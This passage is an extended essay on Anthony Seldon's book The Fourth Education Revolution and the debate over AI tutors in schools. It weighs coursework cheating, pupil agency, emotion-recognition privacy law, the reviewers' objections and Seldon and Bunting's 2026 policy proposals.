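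Bauckham's immediate problem is coursework. In July he promised "far more scrutiny" of plans for written coursework in the reformed qualifications, according to Dyson (2026), in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*. His November article for Schools Week, *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), describes how teachers of A-level English and history now have to look for a style that isn't the pupil's, a sudden rise in quality, and essays much longer than they expected. They must then decide whether their suspicion is strong enough to report to the exam board. He argues to pupils that they may get a better grade in the short term but risk a longer-term gap in what they can do.

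Bauckham and Seldon share a diagnosis, but Bauckham regulates the exams whose end the 2018 book welcomes. The Turkish and Chinese results are an argument for keeping those exams, because pupils who know they will have to work without help in an exam have a reason to practise that way beforehand.

### Passive learners

Seldon's argument about agency appears in a list of urgent steps he wanted, published in the University of Buckingham's launch notice of May 2018. He argued that schools teach the young to be passive learners. Such learners wait for someone to set the task and supply the right answer, and a machine can do both better than a teacher. Unless schools make students active and develop their "free will", he warned, AI "will outwit them".

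"Free will" is a grand term for what Seldon means, which is the habit of deciding for oneself. His argument doesn't depend on whether our choices are determined. His concern about losing this habit is also a fair criticism of schools, because a pupil who has spent eleven years finding out what the examiner wants has had little practice at deciding what they want to know.

Seldon's virtual teacher could make the habit worse. Students in the book's smart school set their own work, but in the Californian schools that Seldon described to the House of Commons Education Committee, each child arrived to find a "playlist" of instructions to follow in order. The software he predicted would detect when pupils lost attention and bring them back with a joke or a prod. That might well help them learn more verbs, but children also have to learn to notice for themselves that their minds have wandered, and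 software that always prompts them first infantilises them by taking away that practice.

Seldon would reply that machines can free people to be human. The launch notice criticises schools for using humans to make the young more like machines, and calls for machines that teach them to be "more fully human". This could work if the software withdrew as pupils grew more capable, as good human tutors do, but the book's virtual teacher stays with them for years.

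Leaton Gray (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in schools*, gives agency a more practical meaning. Drawing on the sociologist Basil Bernstein, she argues that pupils have a right to take part in the systems that govern them and to challenge them. She wants students, teachers and parents to help design educational AI and share its benefits. Being able to find out why software put them in the lower set, and to argue about it, gives a 14-year-old more agency than a lesson on free will does.

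### A tutor that watches

An AI tutor that adapts to a child has to keep records on that child. It needs to know how the pupil did on the last question to choose the next one, and it needs ten years of records to teach the same pupil for ten years. A company usually stores these records, and others may steal them, sell them or use them to judge the pupil later. Seldon acknowledged these risks after the 2018 book, in an article for The National where he lists breaches of confidentiality, hacking, impersonation, discrimination and decisions that nobody can trace.

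The tutor he described to MPs would not only mark answers but also follow pupils' attention by "watching their eyes, looking at their mouths, listening to their voices". He presented this as an advantage and did not mention privacy at that point. The camera that would help the tutor time its jokes would also produce a record of when a child was bored, upset or tired, every school day and in the evenings.

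The record could also be wrong. Leaton Gray notes that software that infers attention or emotion from video relies on assumptions about posture that may not hold across cultures. A girl who looks out of the window may be thinking hard about the question. Critics add that such systems encourage pupils to act attentive, so she may learn to stare at the screen while thinking about something else.

Most of the benefit of personalised learning doesn't require filming pupils' faces. In Eedi's trial, LearnLM used only pupils' answers and typed messages. A school could therefore use an AI tutor like this without allowing cameras.

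Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software may still judge from a typed answer that a pupil is frustrated. Under the European Commission's guidelines, software may track students' eyes during an online exam, but a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention, which is what Seldon's tutor would do. The ban would still apply if a school required pupils to use the tutor at home, although a family could buy a similar app for itself. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

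The United Kingdom has no such ban, and its protections for children may not fully cover this tutor. Schools in England and Wales need a parent's written consent before they use a system that recognises pupils by their faces or fingerprints, but that rule doesn't cover a camera that reads a child's mood without identifying the child. Under the Information Commissioner's children's code, online services should switch off profiling by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, but the code may not cover a product that a school buys and a company runs only on the school's instructions.

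General data protection law does apply, and a school would have to assess the risks before it switched the cameras on. The law does not always require parents' consent, though parents often assume it does. Leaton Gray explains that consent is only one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data, and a school or company can often rely on another. The company must tell people in plain language what it does with their data, which is difficult when the explanation would reveal how a commercially secret algorithm works. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations against using emotion analysis because the technology might not work "yet, or indeed ever", but it did not ban it. A tutor that a school in France could not use might therefore be lawful in England.

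### Profits, and the larger fears

Seldon told the same committee that a few people would make "an awful lot of money" from AI while it stripped the heart out of schools, as Amazon had done to high streets. The comparison only partly holds, because shops closed when their customers went elsewhere, whereas parents will still need somewhere safe for their children to spend the day. Schools are more likely to stay open but lose control of what happens inside them.

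Leaton Gray shows how that could happen with a digital textbook. A school rents the book for a year or two. While students read, the publisher records how long they spend on each page, how attentively they read and what they repeat. It uses the data to build a better product, which it can sell back to the schools that supplied the data for free. The company with the most data gains an advantage that rivals struggle to match, and decisions about which pupils to track, and how, pass from teachers to people the pupils will never meet. She quotes a 2018 press release in which the education company Pearson said it was committed to becoming "the digital winner in education".

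The 2018 book also discusses the dangers of mass joblessness, the subjugation of people by machines, and human extinction. The launch notice is vaguer, referring to a "catastrophic loss" in the quality of life if we get AI wrong. It also includes much smaller worries, such as one expert's fear that children will become "fat, screen addicts" and another's question about whether instant translation will make language teaching obsolete. In City AM, Seldon ranks AI as a bigger threat than environmental collapse, nuclear war or epidemics.

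Joblessness belongs in a book about education because schools have always justified much of what they do by the work it leads to. If machines took most of that work, Seldon and Abidoye's case for educating people to live well would become stronger. But if an AI system became powerful enough to threaten humanity with extinction, the outcome would depend on the companies that built it and the governments that regulated them, and teaching pupils to be more active would make little difference. By putting all these dangers under one heading, the book makes its classroom remedies look either more important than they are or far too small to help.

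### Lessons, frameworks and protocols

The first remedy in the launch notice is to teach every schoolchild about AI "with immediate effect". This is sensible, but it won't stop pupils offloading their work to AI, because many already know the danger and use it anyway. GB News' *AI in schools risks 'dumbing down a generation', report warns* cites a study commissioned by Oxford University Press in which 80% of students aged 13 to 18 said they regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62% said it had harmed their skills and development. Around one in four agreed that AI made it too easy to find answers without doing the work.

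Active learning, the second remedy, addresses the problem more directly. Hughes recommends handwritten notes, reading from the page, oral exams and debate, all of which make it difficult for pupils to hand their thinking over to AI. None of these methods needs new technology, and most would have been familiar in a Victorian school, which is awkward for the book's case for replacing the traditional classroom.

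To address the risks from the software itself, Seldon founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education in 2018 with Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London who studies AI in education, and Priya Lakhani of CENTURY Tech. The institute published an interim report in 2020 and its *Ethical Framework for AI in Education* in March 2021. The framework lists questions for schools and colleges to ask before they buy AI products, under nine objectives that include privacy, equity and autonomy. The autonomy objective is that AI should increase learners' control over their own learning, which is a better test of a virtual teacher than anything in the launch notice. Seldon recounts in The National that the final report also recommended standards marks and ethical training.

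But the framework was voluntary, and Lakhani, one of the institute's three founders, ran a company that sold adaptive software to schools. That experience was useful, since people who have never built such a product tend to write impractical rules, though the tie to the company also left the institute poorly placed to tell schools not to buy such software. The framework was the institute's last major publication. Seldon had already left Buckingham in 2020, and ChatGPT was released the year after the framework was finished.

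In 2023 more than 60 education figures wrote to The Times that the pace of AI had left schools "bewildered". The Morning Star's *Human teaching must be at ‘heart of schools’* reports that Seldon, by then head of Epsom College, warned a week later that plagiarism and deepfakes could do "moral damage" to young people. That year he and Alex Russell, who led a group of state schools, founded a body, which Tucker calls AI and Education, to help schools work out together how to use AI. Seldon's 2023 article for Nord Anglia mentions the Bourne Epsom Protocol, apparently an earlier name for the same project. He explains there that he wanted teachers in charge because governments and legislatures could not be relied on to write the rules, and "certainly not EdTech companies".

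Teachers are the right people to decide when a chatbot should give a hint. They are much less able to find out what a company does with a recording of a child's face, and a head teacher who asks may get only the supplier's assurance. The ban passed by EU legislators is the firmest protection against the kind of AI tutor Seldon described in 2018, which watches pupils as they learn.

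## How reviewers and educators judged the book, and what Seldon argues now

Most reviews of *The Fourth Education Revolution* were short and friendly. Reviewers liked what Seldon and Abidoye wanted children to learn, but several could not see how schools would achieve it. The reviewers were educators, and they mostly accepted the book's claims about the technology without question. The most detailed criticism came in 2021 from a professor of science education, who focused on a single passage.

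Beard, a former teacher who has written his own book on the future of learning, found this one "provocative and engaging" and urged his readers to read it. But he thought it "pulls a punch or two", and wrote that its plans for schools and universities feel "strangely sensible" beside its doomsday scenarios. He had expected something closer to the digital totalitarianism he saw emerging in China, or to billions of listless people staring into laptops. Instead, the book describes tutoring software and more time for children's emotional and physical development.

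Seldon's remarks that year support Beard's assessment. The book warned of a possible disaster, but in September 2018 Seldon told Swift, "We have nothing to be afraid of from AI." He said people had far more to fear from not listening, and that if they got things wrong they could become "useful idiots for the machines". The two positions are compatible if the disaster comes only from neglect, but then every danger becomes a reason for schools to adopt AI sooner rather than try it on a few classes first.

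Terry Freedman, who writes about educational technology, reviewed the book for *Teach Secondary* magazine in 2018. He found it "both fascinating and instructive", liked its up-to-date examples, and thought Seldon performed "a fine balancing act" between opposing views. He also noticed that the index had no entry for parents. The text may still discuss them, but the omission is odd because the book's virtual teacher is available on evenings, weekends and holidays. The adult at home then is usually a parent, who will have to decide how late a child can use it.

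Freedman was less satisfied with the revised edition of 2020. In ICT in Education's *Review of The Fourth Education Revolution Reconsidered*, he recommends it as a comprehensive overview but suggests Seldon might be called a "techno-optimist". Seldon asks in that edition whether it matters if we lose our communities and local jobs, so long as our lives are more convenient, but he doesn't answer. Freedman, whose own answer was "a resounding 'Yes'", found this strange in a book revised during the pandemic, when lockdowns had shown what isolation and money worries do to people.

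### How would it happen?

Contact North, a non-profit body that the government of Ontario funds to support online learning, published two notices of the 2018 book. One calls it easy to read, "if sometimes simplistic", and says Seldon's recommendations are really "action frameworks". The other calls the book "polemic, but nonetheless focused" and picks out its prediction of "uber-like universities", where students would collect small credits and get their qualifications from several institutions working together. It adds that Seldon deals only indirectly with government policy, finance and quality assurance. This is Contact North's most serious criticism, because someone would have to decide whether credits from several institutions add up to a degree, and someone would have to pay for them.

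At the December 2018 hearing, Robert Halfon, who chaired the House of Commons Education Committee, called the book "a very good book" and one of his favourites. When Seldon pointed out that it describes him as a utilitarian, Halfon said he had taken that as a compliment. He then asked how the ideas would work in practice. After hearing about schools in California, he asked again, this time telling the witnesses to imagine they were ministers with a magic wand. Seldon replied that "in 20 years' time we are going to be there" and that getting there would not be easy.

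That is a forecast rather than the plan Halfon had asked for. Abidoye was franker when he told Swift, "We don't quite have all the answers yet." The blog Independent Head had made the same complaint about the abolition of exams. Even Beard, who finished the book convinced that almost everything in schools would change, admitted that it was "not always clear how".

### Edison's films

Beard opens his review with the inventor Thomas Edison, who predicted in 1922 that motion pictures would let schools "obtain one hundred per cent efficiency", compared with about 2% for textbooks. In 1913 Edison had said that films would completely change the school system within ten years, the same period Seldon gave in 2017 for machines to replace teachers. Edison made films and projectors for schools, so he stood to gain if people believed him.

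Nick Hillman, director of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, recalls a longer list of similar predictions in *What does artificial intelligence (AI) mean for education?* (2019), about radio, cassettes, video tapes and free online university courses. He does not mention Seldon's book but is writing about the same promises. He wonders why speakers who announce that teaching will be transformed nearly always do so by standing in front of an audience with a few PowerPoint slides.

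A list of failed predictions is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular. A film ran at one speed for the whole room and could not answer questions, faults that Seldon and Abidoye also find in the factory model. An AI tutor can stop, go back and explain again, so if film failed because it could not respond to a child, that is little reason to expect AI tutors to fail too.

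Hillman's second argument is stronger because it applies to any machine, however clever. He argues that people learn partly to win other people's approval. A pupil who thinks that only software will read an essay has little reason to make it interesting, just as Hillman's own institute would take less trouble over its reports if only machines read them. He also cites research in which students ranked lectures first among ways of learning. He thinks students like lectures because they want to learn alongside others, though he doesn't think lectures teach best.

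Seldon and Abidoye partly agree, since they expect universities to survive only by bringing students together. But they also expect AI to mark pupils' work, and Hillman thinks this would give pupils much less reason to do it well. A school could avoid this by having teachers read some of the essays, but that would take up some of the hours AI was supposed to save.

### A professor's objections

Academic journals took some notice of the book. Dong and Chen (2020), in *Seldon, A., and Abidoye, O.: The fourth education revolution*, reviewed it in three pages in *Higher Education*. The fullest scholarly criticism is by Michael Reiss of University College London, a former schoolteacher. Reiss (2021), in *The use of AI in education*, cites the book as an example of "overenthusiastic pronouncements" about AI and quotes a long passage that promises "an Eton quality teacher for all". He remarks that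 Seldon seems to have written the passage in a rush, then examines it almost phrase by phrase.

Reiss begins with one-to-one teaching. He does not object to it, having taught mostly doctoral students, one at a time, since 2001. But each doctoral student studies something different, whereas teenagers in a class are mostly learning the same things and can learn them from one another. Giving individual maths tutorials to teenagers who were desperate to pass their exams convinced him that group discussion was vital too. Seldon could answer that his shorter lessons leave most of the day for projects, sport and music, which children do together. But each child would still study algebra alone, and Reiss saw discussion help students learn algebra.

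Reiss next objects to Seldon's claim that the virtual teacher will be as effective as the most gifted teacher in the world, "with the added benefit" of understanding each student. Reiss asks how anyone could be a gifted teacher without that understanding. He thinks the passage treats teaching as the delivery of content, which the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire called "banking" education and blamed for stifling critical thought. Reiss infers a lot from the word "added", in a passage he himself thinks was hurried, and Seldon and Abidoye plainly want pupils to think for themselves. Still, Seldon's claim that pupils could do the academic curriculum three times as fast makes most sense if teaching is the delivery of content, which software can speed up.

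Reiss also doubts that a face on a screen could motivate a child. He remembers using all his social skills to judge when to be firm, when to joke, and when to drop the subject and talk about his pupils' lives. "Perhaps he and I taught in rather different sorts of schools," he writes of Seldon. His objection has since gained support, because the pupils in Tennessee mostly didn't use their AI tutor. As a science teacher, Reiss adds that it helps to have someone moving around the laboratory during practical work.

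His last objection to the passage is that new technology in education tends to widen inequality at first, because richer families get it sooner and have better connections. The Medly trial doesn't settle this, because the researchers gave the software to rich and poor alike, whereas his objection is about who gets it when nobody provides it to everyone.

One of Reiss's expectations now looks wrong. He thought it would be harder to build software that taught literature well than software that taught physics, but ChatGPT, which came out the following year, was much better at discussing a poem than at solving a mechanics problem.

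Reiss and Seldon agree that personalised learning will probably be one of AI's main benefits, but they disagree about how soon it will come and how much of it a child should do alone. Reiss expects AI to have perhaps only modest effects on schools for about a decade and profound ones later. He expects it to help pupils with special educational needs first, and to threaten teaching assistants more than teachers.

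### The 2026 report

Seldon's latest proposals answer the reviewers' most common complaint by naming who should act and by when. In September 2026 he and Tim Bunting published *Britain's Greatest Education Opportunity Ever* with the think tank Public First. Bunting is a former partner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and, according to Lucas (2026) in *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report*, a founding partner of Balderton Capital, a London venture capital firm that invests in young technology companies. His background doesn't make the proposals wrong, but a national drive to put AI into schools would create business for the kind of company that venture capitalists back, and in 2018 Seldon himself warned MPs about the money such companies would make.

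Seldon and Bunting argue that England is still educating children "for an AI-less world that no longer exists". Their evidence includes a Public First poll of 4,000 young people in England, which Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (2026) summarises:

| What the poll asked about | Share of young people |
|---|---|
| Have used an AI tool | 87% (90% of those aged 13 to 14) |
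| Agree that they are better at using AI than their teachers | 38% |
| Think it is the job of schools and universities to teach them to use AI tools | two-thirds |
| Think schools and universities are preparing them "very well" for a future with AI | 9% |

The poll is good evidence that AI has reached nearly every teenager, whatever their school's policy. The other answers are harder to interpret. Pupils may feel more skilled than their teachers because they can get an essay out of a chatbot, even if the teachers are better at seeing what is wrong with it. The 9% counts only those who chose "very well". Tes' *AI-savvy students may not see school as ‘legitimate use’ of time* (2026) omits those words, reporting that fewer than one in ten think the education system is preparing them, which ignores anyone who gave a milder yes.

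The report's ten-point plan starts with a "landmark speech" on AI in education, which Seldon and Bunting want the prime minister to give before the end of 2026. They argue that education policy changes only when a prime minister makes it a personal priority. Prime ministers are Seldon's own subject, but giving a speech is easier than acting on a priority. They also want a "Rapid Response Unit", run by an outside expert, to take over responsibility for AI in education and skills temporarily. They asked for it by 1 November, less than six weeks after the report appeared.

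The plan would also have Ofsted downgrade schools and colleges that do not put an effective AI strategy into practice. This is hard to reconcile with Seldon's old complaints about Ofsted and teachers' paperwork, because inspectors would have one more thing to grade and teachers one more document to write. The plan is also premature, because inspectors would have little evidence of what an effective strategy is until the Education Endowment Foundation reports on its new trials of AI in secondary schools, which begin in 2027.

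### Two lanes for assessment

Seldon's position has changed most clearly on exams. The book welcomed their end in 2018, but he and Bunting now propose a "two-lane" model. In one lane, pupils would sit a few secure, supervised exams at key moments in their education. In the other, AI would help evaluate their understanding continuously. The University of Sydney has used the same name since 2023 for a similar division between secure assessments and open ones in which students may use AI.

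This is a better plan than the book's. Supervised exams show what pupils can do without help, and continuous assessment shows a teacher what to teach next week. The difficulty is deciding whether continuous assessment should count towards a pupil's grade. If it does, pupils have a motive to let a chatbot do the work, a problem Ofqual already has with coursework. Its chief regulator has warned, as Dyson reports, against "the idea AI-generated output is a substitute for human endeavour". If it doesn't count, grades depend entirely on a handful of exams, and a pupil who is ill that week loses more than under the present system.

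### What else has changed

Much of Seldon's case is the same as in 2018. He told Swift that AI was "the Cinderella subject", and he now calls education "Britain's Cinderella sector" for technology. He still thinks that Britain is falling behind other countries and that AI could reduce disadvantage and encourage independent minds. He also remains confident in people, and said "I think humans will win" when he spoke to Tucker in March 2026.

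Seldon and Bunting acknowledge dangers that affect classrooms more directly than the extinction the book envisions. They include cognitive offloading, cheating, deepfakes, the abuse of personal data, unequal access and "a diminishing of the inherent humanity of learning". Schools can do something about all of these, which partly answers Beard's objection.

Seldon has also changed his mind about who should lead. In 2023 he wanted teachers in charge, but now he and his co-author, a technology investor, are asking the prime minister, the Department for Education and Ofsted to act. Turning to government makes sense because voluntary efforts since 2023 have left schools waiting for guidance, but it gives teachers less say than he once promised them.

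### The replies

Others share Seldon's view that schools are unprepared. Two weeks before the report came out, the Commons education committee heard that school leaders were struggling to keep up with AI, according to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). Helen Hayes, the committee's current chair, says in Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026) that schools "urgently need" a framework for AI. But guidance and a framework are milder requests than a penalty from Ofsted. Such a penalty would add to schools' accountability, which Duncan Baldwin of the Association of School and College Leaders told MPs in 2018 was one of the things that would stall change.

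In a polite but general reply, a government spokesperson told Greensheets that AI "presents significant opportunities and challenges" and that the refreshed curriculum would emphasise spoken language and mathematical literacy, teach digital skills and help pupils to spot disinformation. The spokesperson did not address the speech, the unit, the inspections or the two lanes. The new education secretary, Lucy Powell, was leading the reforms, the spokesperson added. Powell is the MP who warned Seldon in 2018 that more rote learning would fill any time he freed. The promised curriculum is not rote learning, but the spokesperson did not indicate that Powell plans to free any of the school day.
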